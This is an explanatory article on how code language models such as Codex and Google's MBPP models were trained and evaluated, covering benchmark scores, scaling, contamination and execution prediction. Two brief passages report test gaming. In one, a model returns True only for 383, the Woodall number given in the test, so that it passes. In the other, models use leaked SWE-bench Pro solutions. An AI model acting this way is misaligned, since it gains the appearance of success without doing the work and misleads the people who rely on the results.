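In the summer of 2021, teams at OpenAI and Google published tests of much larger models on short Python functions. OpenAI's largest Codex model had 12 billion parameters and Google's largest model had 137 billion, compared with 374 million for PyMT5. Both teams ran the generated programs to measure how often they worked. Codex had trained on far more Python than Google's models.

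### How OpenAI trained Codex

In May 2020, Chen and colleagues collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. The unique files under 1 MB came to 179 GB. They then removed files that looked machine-generated, had very long lines or contained few letters and digits. This left 159 GB, about six times as much code as PyMT5 used in the first stage of its training.

They then trained GPT models of eight sizes, from 12 million to 12 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of this code. The models had the same design as GPT-3, apart from the added tokens for runs of spaces.

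Codex learned only to predict the next token in ordinary Python files. It needed no separate collection of descriptions paired with programs, because a docstring comes right before the code it describes, and predicting what follows a docstring is the same task as writing a function from a description. Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) point out in *CodeGen* that this training signal is noisy, because only some code has comments and the comments can be wrong or uninformative. When Chen and colleagues trained a version of Codex to write docstrings, its output included "I just found this function online", presumably because real comments on GitHub say similar things.

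### One attempt or a hundred

The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval's 164 problems, or about 47, with one sample per problem. A GPT model of the same size without Codex's training on code solved none. Chen and colleagues still expected a strong student who had completed an introductory computer science course to solve more problems than Codex.

With 100 samples per problem, at least one program was right for about 72% of the problems. The summary of the paper gives 70.2%, but the table of results gives 72.3%. The gain from more samples depends on how likely each one is to be right. For three of the problems, Chen and colleagues report that a single sample had a 90%, 17% or 0.5% chance of passing. From these figures, the chances of at least one success are:

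| Chance per sample | 1 sample | 10 samples | 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 17% | 17% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

Codex solved 46.8% of the problems when it generated ten samples for each. It would have solved 97% if every sample had the average 28.8% chance of being correct, but the chance was much lower for many problems.

Samples also have to differ from one another to be worth drawing. A setting called temperature controls this. If the model gives possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then at temperature T it samples token i with probability

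pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

If the model gives `>` a probability of 0.6 and `%` a probability of 0.4, it writes `>` 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 62% of the time at 0.8. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 when drawing a single sample and 0.8 when drawing 100.

Chen and colleagues found that, without tests to select among a model's programs, choosing the one with the highest average log-probability per token worked better than choosing the one with the highest total probability. Choosing by total probability could do slightly worse than picking at random. It favours short programs, because each added token lowers the total.

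### Training on functions that work

Much of the Python on GitHub, such as classes, settings files, scripts and stored data, has little to do with writing functions from docstrings. Chen and colleagues therefore made a second training set of standalone functions that do what their descriptions say.

About 10,000 problems came from websites for programming contests and interview practice, and about 40,000 more came from software projects with automatic tests. The researchers ran those tests and recorded the inputs and outputs of every function they used. For example, if a project's tests call `sum_large_evens([1200, 7, 1500])` and get 2700, that pair becomes a test for a new attempt at the function.

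Some of these problems had vague descriptions or functions that gave different results on different runs. To filter these out, the researchers had Codex try each problem 100 times and dropped those it never solved. They then fine-tuned Codex on the rest and called the result Codex-S.

Codex-S solved 37.7% of HumanEval with one sample, and 77.5% when a problem counted as solved if at least one of 100 samples was correct. Choosing one of the 100 by average log-probability, without using the tests, solved 44.5%. Across all model sizes, the extra training added an average of 6.5 percentage points with one sample and 15.1 with 100. A fairly small amount of well-matched data clearly improved results, as it did with the 374 problems that Google's team used.

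### Contest problems were much harder

Most APPS problems ask for a whole program from a long description, and Codex's pass rate fell steeply as instructions accumulated. Chen and colleagues gave the original Codex one example of the expected input and output as a hint, but didn't train it on APPS:

| Model and number of samples | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 1 sample | 4.14% | 0.14% | 0.02% |
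| Codex, any of 1,000 correct | 25.02% | 3.70% | 3.23% |
| Codex, 1 of 1,000 chosen with the example tests | 22.78% | 2.64% | 3.04% |
| GPT-Neo, fine-tuned on APPS, 1 sample | 3.90% | 0.57% | 0.00% |

On the hardest APPS problems, Codex produced a correct program about once in 5,000 attempts. GPT-Neo, a much smaller model fine-tuned on APPS, did about as well as Codex on the introductory problems and better on the interview problems.

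The third row is the most realistic for a contest, because each description contains three examples that a contestant can use to check programs before submitting one. Checking programs this way gave Codex most of the benefit of 1,000 samples. Some of the remaining failures were correct programs that ran out of time. If these had counted, the interview score with 1,000 samples would have been 7.94% instead of 3.70%.

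### A much larger model with less code

Austin and colleagues at Google instead trained general language models of 244 million to 137 billion parameters on web pages, conversations and Wikipedia. They didn't deliberately include source files, but web pages that mixed code with text, such as tutorials and question-and-answer sites, made up 18.7 billion of the 2.81 trillion tokens, or 0.7%.

"Program Synthesis with Large Language Models" tested its models on 500 MBPP problems. Each input contained a few example problems with solutions, then the new problem's description and its three tests. With 80 samples per problem, the largest model found at least one passing program for 59.6% of the problems. But only about 17% of all its samples passed, and for many of the problems it solved, just one or two of the 80 programs were correct.

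The share of problems solved rose roughly in line with the logarithm of model size:

share solved ≈ a + b · log N

Here N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants, so each doubling of the model adds about the same number of percentage points. There was no sign of a slowdown at the largest sizes. For a sample of 100 problems, Austin and colleagues give exact scores for three models:

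| Parameters | Original problems solved | Edited problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 35% | 45% |
| 68 billion | 48% | 61% |
| 137 billion | 63% | 79% |

The last doubling raised the score more than the eightfold increase before it did, but with only 100 problems, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points.

The last column shows that the same 137-billion-parameter model solved 16 more of the 100 problems after the researchers clarified descriptions and corrected tests. It gained about as much from having twice as many parameters as the next model.

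The choice of solved examples in the input had a large effect too. The 59.6% comes from a particularly good set, and many other sets did far worse. When Austin and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of the sets led to a solution, the share rose to 66.4%. The score fell to 43.2% when the input gave only the new problem's description and function name, without its tests. Including one test raised it to 55.2%, perhaps because a single test already shows what the function takes and returns.

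Fine-tuning on 374 other MBPP problems added about 10 points at most model sizes.

### Why 59.6% isn't better than 28.8%

It would be easy to conclude that Google's model was twice as good as Codex, but 59.6% counts success in any of 80 attempts and 28.8% is for one attempt. The closest matching figures are:

| Attempts per problem | Codex on HumanEval | Google's largest model on MBPP |
|---|---|---|
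| 1 | 28.8% | about 17% |
| Many | 72.3% (100 samples) | 59.6% (80 samples) |

Even these figures come from different problems, prompts and temperatures. MBPP also seems easier than HumanEval. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (Riddell, Ni and Cohan, 2024) gives scores on both for three later models, and all three did better on MBPP. Pythia-12B, for example, solved 17.8% of MBPP but 9.8% of HumanEval. Codex's lead was therefore probably larger than the table suggests, even though its model was 11 times smaller than Google's.

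### Did the code data matter most?

GPT-Neo and GPT-J, two open models from 2021, help show how much the code mattered. Both trained on the Pile, a collection of mostly English text that includes about 8% GitHub code. GPT-Neo, with 2.7 billion parameters, solved 6.4% of HumanEval with one sample. Chen and colleagues found that this roughly matched a Codex model with 85 million parameters, about 30 times fewer. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, solved 11.6%, slightly less than the 13.2% solved by a Codex model 20 times smaller.

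The best test of code data came a year later. Nijkamp and colleagues trained models of four sizes on the Pile, continued on code in six programming languages, and then on Python alone. After each stage they measured the share of HumanEval problems solved with one sample:

| Parameters | The Pile | Then six languages | Then Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 2.1% | 6.7% | 12.8% |
| 2.7 billion | 6.7% | 14.5% | 23.7% |
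| 6.1 billion | 10.4% | 18.2% | 26.1% |
| 16.1 billion | 14.2% | 18.3% | 29.3% |

After all three training stages, the smallest model scored nearly as high as the largest model after only the first stage, though the largest had 46 times as many parameters. At every size, code data at least doubled the score.

The table somewhat overstates the effect of the data, because each stage also gave the models more training. The Python code may also have included some of HumanEval's solutions, since Nijkamp and colleagues collected it in October 2021, three months after OpenAI had published the test on GitHub.

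### Size helped when there was enough training

The Codex models give the clearest evidence on the effect of size, because all eight were trained on the same data. With one sample per problem, their scores rose from 2.0% at 12 million parameters to 13.2% at 300 million and 28.8% at 12 billion. Each tenfold increase in size added about 9 percentage points on average.

Chen and colleagues also measured the loss, which shows how badly a model predicts the next token in code it hasn't seen. The loss was proportional to

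(N / 5.92×10⁷)^(−0.13)

so doubling the number of parameters reduced it by about 9%.

Size did not help every model. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022) tested two versions of CodeParrot, a model trained only on Python. The 110-million-parameter version solved 3.8% of HumanEval problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version solved 3.6%. Both had trained on 26 billion tokens, about a quarter of Codex's total.

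Later experiments suggest that large code models need an unusual amount of data. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models of different sizes on different amounts of code. One of the formulas they fitted to the results is

L = 0.2193 + 534.374 / N^0.4853 + 76.0743 / D^0.2983

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows.

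With Codex's 100 billion tokens, the data term is 0.040. The size term is also about 0.04 for a model with 300 million parameters, but only 0.007 for the largest Codex, which has 12 billion. By this formula, that model would have gained much more from extra data than from extra parameters. These numbers are rough, because the largest Codex is bigger than any model Luo and colleagues trained, and the values depend on their set-up.

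In a comparison of three training setups with the same large amount of computing power, the best used about 150 tokens per parameter, far more than the 20 usually recommended for ordinary text. The largest Codex model was trained on about 8 tokens of code per parameter, in addition to GPT-3's earlier training.

### Sampling could stand in for size

More attempts could make up for a smaller model, as long as tests were available to identify the correct programs. The 300-million-parameter Codex solved 36.3% of HumanEval problems with 100 samples per problem, while the largest Codex solved 28.8% with one. The smaller model has one-fortieth as many parameters, so 100 attempts with it need only about two and a half times as much computation as one attempt with the largest.

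For a user without tests, the large model is better because a single program from it is correct 28.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the small model. Sampling also helps a very weak model only a little. The Codex model with 12 million parameters went from 2.0% with one sample to 8.6% with 100.

### Starting from English made little difference

Chen and colleagues expected Codex to benefit from GPT-3's knowledge of English, because the requests were in English. Starting from GPT-3's trained networks made training faster, but the final models were no better than models that started from random settings. They suggest the code dataset may have been large enough to make the earlier training unnecessary. PyMT5's developers had seen something similar with GPT-2.

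Other evidence seems to contradict this. Xu, Alon and colleagues trained PolyCoder, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, on code in 12 languages and no other text. It did slightly worse than GPT-Neo, which is the same size and trained mostly on English. They counted the tokens each model had seen:

| Model | Parameters | HumanEval, 1 sample | All tokens | Code tokens | Python tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
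| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | 5.6% | 39 billion | 39 billion | 2.5 billion |
| CodeParrot | 1.5 billion | 3.6% | 26 billion | 26 billion | 26 billion |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 6.4% | 420 billion | 31.9 billion | 4.3 billion |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 11.6% | 402 billion | 30.5 billion | 4.1 billion |
| Codex | 2.5 billion | 21.4% | 100 billion, after GPT-3's training | 100 billion | 100 billion |

Xu, Alon and colleagues suspect that text about programming, such as discussions on question-and-answer sites, helped GPT-Neo. But PolyCoder was also trained on less Python and was still improving when training ended.

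Both findings can be right. Luo and colleagues found that mixing ordinary text into the training data improved code prediction at small computing budgets and worsened it at large ones. PolyCoder had relatively little training, so text might have helped it, while Codex had enough code not to need text.

### What the comparisons can't separate

Codex and GPT-Neo differ in more than the amount of Python they were trained on. Codex's training files were filtered differently, it had special tokens for spaces, and it could take twice as much input as PolyCoder, a close relative of GPT-Neo. Nobody outside OpenAI can retrain Codex with just one of these factors changed, because its training data isn't public.

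The amount of Python in the training data doesn't fully explain the differences in performance. CodeParrot was trained on six times as many Python tokens as GPT-Neo but solved fewer problems. Its developers largely followed the Codex method and used about the same amount of data on disk, yet a Codex model less than half its size solved 16.2% of the problems. The Codex model was trained four times as much, which probably explains part of that gap, but no published experiment shows how much.

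Google's results can't settle the question either. Size helped a model trained on little code, but Austin and colleagues didn't train a version on GitHub code for comparison.

The evidence is strongest for training on code, because it improved results in several families of models and at every size. Larger models also did better, but mainly when they were trained enough to benefit from their size. Sampling several answers per problem raised scores the most, but this helped only users who could check them.

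The change in 2021 was to combine these existing ingredients on a much larger scale. OpenAI had the data and the GPT-3 design by mid-2020, and systems such as SPoC were already checking many candidate programs against tests.

### What replaced the built-in grammar?

Grammar-based systems such as TranX could produce only valid Python. Codex and Google's models had no such constraint but usually produced valid code. Even the smallest model that Austin and colleagues tested, with 244 million parameters, wrote valid syntax about 80% of the time. Errors became much less common as the models grew. For the largest model, more than 63% of failures were programs that ran but gave the wrong result.

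Since 80% of the samples were already valid, a grammar could have increased the number of valid programs by at most a quarter. With dozens of samples per problem, a few invalid ones matter little, because Python rejects them immediately.

The search method also changed. The grammar-based systems used beam search, but Austin and colleagues found that it did worse than every kind of random sampling they tried, because it often kept repeating the same lines. Sampling programs at random and then testing them worked much better.

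Researchers still use grammar and type rules to restrict what models write, but this approach has become a small specialty. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies on making generated code more readable, efficient or secure. Only 18 were mainly about controlling which tokens a model chooses, by grammar or other means.

### GitHub Copilot

On 29 June 2021, eight days before Chen and colleagues published their results, GitHub opened a technical preview of Copilot, a programming assistant based on Codex. GitHub (2021) wrote that Copilot used the code a programmer was working on to suggest whole lines or entire functions, and that it worked especially well for Python, JavaScript, TypeScript, Ruby and Go.

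Copilot started as an extension for the Visual Studio Code editor, with a small group of testers and plans for a paid version, according to Visual Studio Magazine (2021). GitHub's chief executive, Nat Friedman, said that GitHub had been building it with OpenAI for a year and that hundreds of its own developers used it daily. Work therefore began around the middle of 2020, soon after OpenAI's demonstration at Build.

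Copilot used a separate production version of Codex, so its success rate may have differed from the published scores. Programmers could ignore or correct Copilot's mistakes, as they could with IntelliCode Compose, but Copilot was the first widely noticed product to suggest complete functions based on a comment.

### HumanEval and MBPP in 2026

Scores on HumanEval rose quickly. A later Codex model, code-davinci-002, solved 47.0% of the problems with one sample, according to figures collected by Nijkamp and colleagues. For the leading models in spring 2026, CodeSOTA, a website that compiles benchmark results, lists 97.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini, 96.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 95.1% for GPT-5. The order means very little, since o4-mini is older than GPT-5 and leads it by fewer than four problems.

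*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports a similar result for HumanEvalFix, in which the model must repair a faulty version of each function. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all of them. Kadam considers both HumanEval and MBPP saturated, meaning nearly every model passes and the scores no longer show which model is better. Researchers now use even the versions with extra tests mainly to compare with older work.

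Some of this success may come from memorization. Riddell and colleagues searched two public training sets for programs that exactly matched the reference solutions, either as text or in structure, ignoring names. In the Pile, they found matches for 12.2% of HumanEval problems and 3.6% of MBPP problems. In the Stack, a larger collection of code from 2022, they found matches for 18.9% and 20.8%.

The Pile dates from 2020, before HumanEval existed, so its matches can't be copies of HumanEval. Short functions tend to look alike. The solution to one MBPP problem checks whether all the numbers in a list are different by comparing the length of the list with the length of the set of its items, and the same comparison appears in a function that checks a graph. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that writing HumanEval by hand didn't guarantee new problems. The training data for Codex in 2021 may therefore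 have included some of the answers.

Models did better on problems they had seen in training. StarCoderBase, which was trained on the Stack, solved 30.5% of HumanEval, but only 22.6% when Riddell and colleagues removed the problems with an exact match in the training data. The problems it had seen might also be easier, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation on MBPP, where models trained on the Pile generally did worse on the problems StarCoderBase had seen than on the others.

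Removing the matches did not change the ranking of the three models that Riddell and colleagues compared, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that models ranked differently on contaminated and uncontaminated tests.

Estimates of how much of MBPP has leaked vary widely, partly because researchers count different things:

- Austin and colleagues found that 3.3% of the problems had more than half the lines of their solution somewhere in Google's training data.
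- *MHPP* (2024) puts the share of contaminated test problems at 65.4%, based on a leak-detection tool. It suggests that some of the people who wrote MBPP took their questions from websites, since the instructions allowed them to consult the internet.
- Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for the same task in different words or code. They found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model.

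The last result is less surprising given that MBPP contains tasks many programmers have had to write, such as flattening a nested list. But it means that developers can't easily keep the test separate from the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues combined the filters that several AI companies had described with other standard methods, and removed only 0.57% of the MBPP duplicates.

Fine-tuning Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the MBPP problems raised its score by 2 percentage points on that half and by 7 on the other half, which was left out of the fine-tuning. Such gains mostly didn't carry over to related tests, so a model can become better at MBPP's kind of problem without becoming much better at programming.

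Harder tests have had the same problem. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real problems in existing software projects. OpenAI called it increasingly contaminated in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. Kadam reports that every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. By September 2026, the best system solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified, and researchers had found models using leaked solutions on SWE-bench Pro.

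## What did the large models still get wrong?

Most failures of Google's largest model in 2021 were valid programs that didn't do what the description specified. Austin and colleagues studied the problems on which most of the model's samples failed, and Chen and colleagues looked for weaknesses in Codex. Neither team published counts for each kind of mistake, so their examples show which kinds could occur but not how common each was.

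### Part of the task, or a more familiar task

One MBPP problem asks for the largest difference between the number of zeros and the number of ones in any substring of a string such as `110000`. The whole string has four zeros and two ones, a difference of 2, but the substring `0000` has a difference of 4. One of the model's programs counted zeros and ones correctly, but not for every substring. Checking every substring usually takes a loop, which the description implies only through the word "any".

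Another programming problem was to find the longest palindromic subsequence, the longest series of letters, picked from a string in order, that reads the same in both directions. The model's program recorded the positions of matching letters but never used them, and it had no code to build palindromes or find the longest.

The model did best on single operations, such as finding the larger of two numbers, and on common interview questions, such as merging several sorted inputs into one. Merging takes several operations, so familiarity probably helped as well as simplicity.

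The model could also mistake a task for a more familiar one. Asked to reverse only the vowels in a string, it wrote a program that finds the vowels. Asked for the largest number that a list of digits can form, it returned the largest digit, which for 1, 2 and 3 gives 3 instead of 321. Austin and colleagues note that the web is full of programs that find the largest number in a list. They call both mistakes "linguistic off-by-one" errors, because a small difference in wording makes a large difference in meaning.

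Much smaller networks had made similar mistakes. In 2017, Yin and Neubig's system wrote the loop for the HearthStone card "Brawl" but left out the exception that spares one minion.

### Operations on the wrong variable

Chen and colleagues gave Codex a docstring with four variables, and it wrote the four lines below it:

```python
def do_work(x, y, z, w):
    """Add 3 to y, then subtract 4
    from both x and w. Return the
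    product of the four numbers."""
    t = y + 3
    u = x - 4
    v = z * w
    return v
```

Suppose x is 6, y is 2, z is 3 and w is 7. After the changes, the four numbers are 2, 5, 3 and 3, and their product is 90. Codex's function returns 3 × 7, or 21. It correctly calculates `t` as 5 and `u` as 2 but leaves them out of the product, and it never subtracts 4 from `w`. Correcting only the subtraction would give 9, and correcting only the product would give 210, so either mistake alone makes the answer wrong.

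Such mistakes were more likely when the docstring had many operations and variables. Codex's success also fell steeply with longer lists of instructions, but that is a separate weakness, since that test needed only one main variable. `do_work` has no loop, but using the wrong variable in a loop can have worse effects. One of the NAPS programs from 2018 never stopped because it updated the wrong variable on each pass.

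Codex also used undefined functions and variables. Google's model often failed to import modules it used, such as `re`, which searches text for patterns.

A person could usually correct a missing import with one remark. Austin and colleagues tested this kind of help on 50 problems from the edited version of MBPP. Participants could give the model up to four one-sentence hints, with no large pieces of code in them. The model solved 30% of the problems at first, 55% after one hint and more than 65% after four. One hint helped more than giving the model five attempts.

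Some hints supplied details missing from the description. For example, one problem asked for the most common words, and only its tests showed that the function should return the top four. But the model rarely responded well when a participant asked it to go back to its previous answer.

Codex also tended to write worse code than it was capable of when its prompt contained subtle bugs, even when instructed to write correct code. The effect was stronger in larger models. Chen and colleagues explain that a model trained to predict the next token produces code that resembles its training data, which isn't always what the user wants.

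### A branch in place of a loop

One of the MBPP programs in the section on measurement passed its tests by returning `True` for 383 and `False` for everything else. The task was to recognise Woodall numbers, which have the form n · 2ⁿ − 1, such as 1, 7, 23, 63, 159 and 383. Google's model had the tests in its input and wrote a branch for the only Woodall number in them. A correct version has to do the calculation, for example with a loop:

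```python
def is_woodall(x):
    n = 1
    while n * 2**n - 1 < x:
        n += 1
    return n * 2**n - 1 == x
```

Austin and colleagues found the hard-coded answer "perhaps somewhat alarming", but also a sign that the model had some notion of how tests relate to code. Such answers were probably rare. The model solved 59.0% of the problems when its input showed two of the three tests and 58.4% when it showed all three. If it had often copied answers from the tests, seeing the third should have raised its score, because a program had to pass that test too.

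### Could the models predict what a program does?

A programmer who understands a short function can usually work out what it returns. Austin and colleagues therefore gave their 137-billion-parameter model an input for an MBPP function and asked for the output. They varied whether the model also saw the function's code, its description and examples of other inputs with their outputs. In a harder version, an answer counted only if the model got two outputs right:

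| What the model saw | One output right | Two outputs right |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 16.4% | 8.6% |
| Description | 17.6% | 8.4% |
| Code and description | 15.6% | 9.0% |
| Examples | 27.2% | 10.2% |
| Description and examples | 28.6% | 12.8% |
| Code and examples | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| All three | 24.6% | 9.8% |

The examples came in pairs in the first column, and there was only one in the second.

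The model scored 11 points higher with only the two examples than with only the code, although the code determines the output exactly and the examples leave many possibilities open. Adding the code to the description and examples lowered the score by 4 points. The model was apparently better at guessing a pattern from examples than at following a program.

Fine-tuning on 5,236 exercises of this kind, made from 374 problems, raised the score with code alone to 20.8%. No combination scored above 29%, with or without fine-tuning.

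Austin and colleagues concluded that the models had learned little about what programs mean from reading their text. In their view, a model can't be said to understand the programs it writes unless it can predict their outputs for simple inputs. In a footnote, however, they call their test "perhaps slightly unfair", because they had not trained the model on a much larger set of executions.

Such training might matter because, as *CodeAlchemy* (2026) points out, a line like `x = foo(y)` shows a model how people write calls, but not what values `x` can take or which branches run inside `foo`.

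### Writing out the steps

The test also required an immediate answer. A transformer performs a fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, however many times the loop in the program repeats. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) therefore trained the same Google model to write out the steps of a program's execution in a "scratchpad" before giving the result.

One of their test programs doubles a number twice. With clearer names, and without a line that only adds 0, it is:

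```python
def double_twice(n):
    passes = 2
    while passes > 0:
        passes -= 1
        n *= 2
    return n
```

For `double_twice(8)`, the trace lists the variables and the line that runs next. Slightly simplified, it looks like this:

```
n = 8                 passes = 2
n = 8,  passes = 2    while passes > 0:
n = 8,  passes = 2    passes -= 1
n = 8,  passes = 1    n *= 2
n = 16, passes = 1    while passes > 0:
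n = 16, passes = 1    passes -= 1
n = 16, passes = 0    n *= 2
n = 32, passes = 0    while passes > 0:
n = 32, passes = 0    return n
```

With traces, each step needs only a small change to the line above, and the model can look back at earlier values instead of calculating everything at once. On 200 simple generated programs with `while` loops and `if` statements, the fine-tuned model got 41.5% right with traces and 20% without them.

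On MBPP, the result depended on the training data. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues used the 212 test problems whose traces fitted into 512 tokens, and counted a problem only if all three outputs were right:

| Training data | Immediate answer | Written trace |
|---|---|---|
| 374 MBPP problems | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| the same, plus 17,000 programs that the model had written | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| the same, plus contest programs and single lines of Python | – | 26.6% |

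The extra programs in the second row didn't have to be correct, because running any program shows what it does. They more than tripled the score when the model learned the steps from traces, but halved it when the model learned only the immediate answers, so the footnote was only partly right that more executions help. Even the best version got at least one output wrong on nearly three quarters of the problems.

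### Loops and branches in later models

*CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) made output prediction a standard test. Its benchmark has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, chosen so that a good programmer could work out each result in about a minute. GPT-4 predicted 63% of the outputs correctly when it answered immediately and 82% when it wrote out its reasoning first.

One of its failures without reasoning was on a loop equivalent to this one:

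```python
def extend(items):
    size = len(items)
    for position in range(1 - size, 0):
        items.append(items[position])
    return items
```

Negative positions count from the end of a list, and this list grows on every pass. For `[2, 6, 1, 3, 1]`, the loop adds 6, 3, 6 and 6. GPT-4 answered that it adds 6, 1, 3 and 1, which would be right if the positions still referred to the original list.

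GPT-4 could also get a single branch wrong after writing out its reasoning. One function returns "Half Life" if a number is between 0 and 1,000 and isn't 6174, and "Not found" otherwise. GPT-4 consistently answered "Half Life" for 6173, even though 6173 is greater than 1,000.

By the end of 2025, the best models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both scored about 99% on the benchmark (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*). When tested on ten new inputs for each function, Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99%, but GPT-5.2 fell to 80% and got all the inputs right for only 56% of the functions. Renaming the variables in the original functions lowered GPT-5.2's score to 76%.

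Memorized answers could explain part of this drop, since CRUXEval had been public for almost two years when GPT-5.2 came out. When Spiess and colleagues added instructions about types and errors to the prompt, GPT-5.2's score on the original inputs also fell to 76%, about the same as on the new ones, which fits that explanation.

Some of the new inputs made a program run forever. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised none of 36 such cases, and Gemini 3 Pro recognised 23. But in that prompt, Spiess and colleagues asked for an output without mentioning that a program might fail. When they told GPT-5.2 to consider errors, it correctly predicted 81% of all failures, up from 15%.

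Across 14 models, most of them fairly small, average accuracy fell from 58.5% on programs that made at most one loop or branch decision during a run to 33.7% on those that made more than 27. Gemini 3 Pro showed no such decline.

Programs in CRUXEval are very short, and the final output shows only the end of a run. *CodeSense* (2025) also asks which branches a program takes, how often a loop repeats, and what values the variables have afterwards. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs*, asked similar questions about 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly from programming contests. One of them contains a loop equivalent to this:

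```python
for char in text:
    if char == '0':
        new_zeros, new_ones = 1, zeros + ones
    else:
        new_zeros, new_ones = ones, zeros + 1
    total += new_ones
    zeros, ones = new_zeros, new_ones
```

The counters start at 0, and the program prints `total` at the end. For the short input `00110`, the loop runs five times and the result is 9. The long input has 1,002 characters and gives 251,502. The models also had to state the values of three variables after 501 passes, and again after the loop had finished. They could not run any code:

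| Model | Short run | Long run | Values inside the loop | Values after the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 93.0% | 77.0% | 65.5% | 63.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning off | 46.2% | 32.9% | 7.8% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 91.5% | 71.0% | 52.8% | 39.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, reasoning off | 19.2% | 14.5% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Reasoning made the largest difference, as Nye, Andreassen and colleagues' results would suggest. Longer runs were harder, but the number of passes may not be the only reason, since a longer input can also bring larger numbers and different branches. The last two columns are harder partly because the model has to get several values right at once. The number of possible paths through a program's code had no consistent relationship with errors.

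### Does learning to run programs help in writing them?

Training a model on executions should improve its programs if it writes faulty ones because it doesn't know what code does, but the early evidence was mixed. Austin and colleagues found that their largest model solved 3.6% more MBPP problems after fine-tuning on program outputs than after fine-tuning on writing programs. In Nye, Andreassen and colleagues' comparison, however, the model solved 54% of the problems after much larger training on traces, while the original solved 62%.

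Models that got better at writing programs didn't necessarily get better at predicting what they would do. WizardCoder, a version of the open model Code Llama with extra training on programming tasks, scored 73.2% on HumanEval, up from Code Llama's 53.7%, but Gu and colleagues found no comparable gain on CRUXEval.

*CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the largest experiment with traces, a model trained on the executions of more than 120 million Python functions. To measure the effect of this data, the team trained smaller models with and without it. Traces raised output prediction accuracy on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. But on SWE-bench Verified, where models fix problems in real software, the score went from 18.6% to 18.4%. Adding records of an AI agent working on software projects then raised that score to 22.1%.

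Fixing software involves finding the right file, editing it and running tests, so understanding single functions better may make little difference. The result doesn't rule out a benefit for short programs. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) reports that a different approach improves coding. The approach is to rewrite traces as explanations in ordinary language, train a model on them, and then reward the model for predicting outputs correctly.

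A model that can reason doesn't need traces to get strong results. The FAIR CodeGen Team asked models whether each of 230 programs would eventually stop. The team had expected this to be hard because no method can answer the question for every program. With reasoning, its own model and Qwen3-32B, an ordinary language model, both got about 94% right. Without reasoning, the team's model got 37%, less than the 50% it would have scored by always answering that the program stops.

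### Do the models understand code?

The 2021 models' poor output prediction was good evidence that they couldn't reliably follow programs in a single step, but weaker evidence that they had learned nothing about what programs do. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) trained a transformer only to predict the next token in programs for moving around a grid. Each program came after examples of the grid before and after a run, but the training data never showed the states in between. A separate classifier could still extract those states from the transformer's internal activity, and its accuracy improved as the transformer's training progressed.

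A classifier might learn to work out the program states by itself, so Jin and Rinard developed a further test to separate the classifier's contribution from the network's. Their result contradicts the general claim that a model can't learn what programs do by predicting text. But they used a small programming language, and every program came with examples of its effect, whereas most Python code on GitHub has no such examples.

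The later results suggest that much of the failure on short programs came from having to answer immediately. With reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on short runs rose from 46% to 93%. GPT-5.2's drop on renamed variables is evidence against this explanation, because renaming doesn't change what a program does. Gemini 3 Pro lost less than a point in the same test, so not all large models have this weakness.

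Mistakes on long loops are harder to interpret. A model that handled each pass correctly 99.97% of the time would still get a loop of 1,002 passes wrong about a quarter of the time, even if it understood every line. Chen, Bucur and colleagues point out that correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model may follow the updates one by one, derive a formula for the result or recognise a familiar algorithm, and accuracy scores can't distinguish between these methods.
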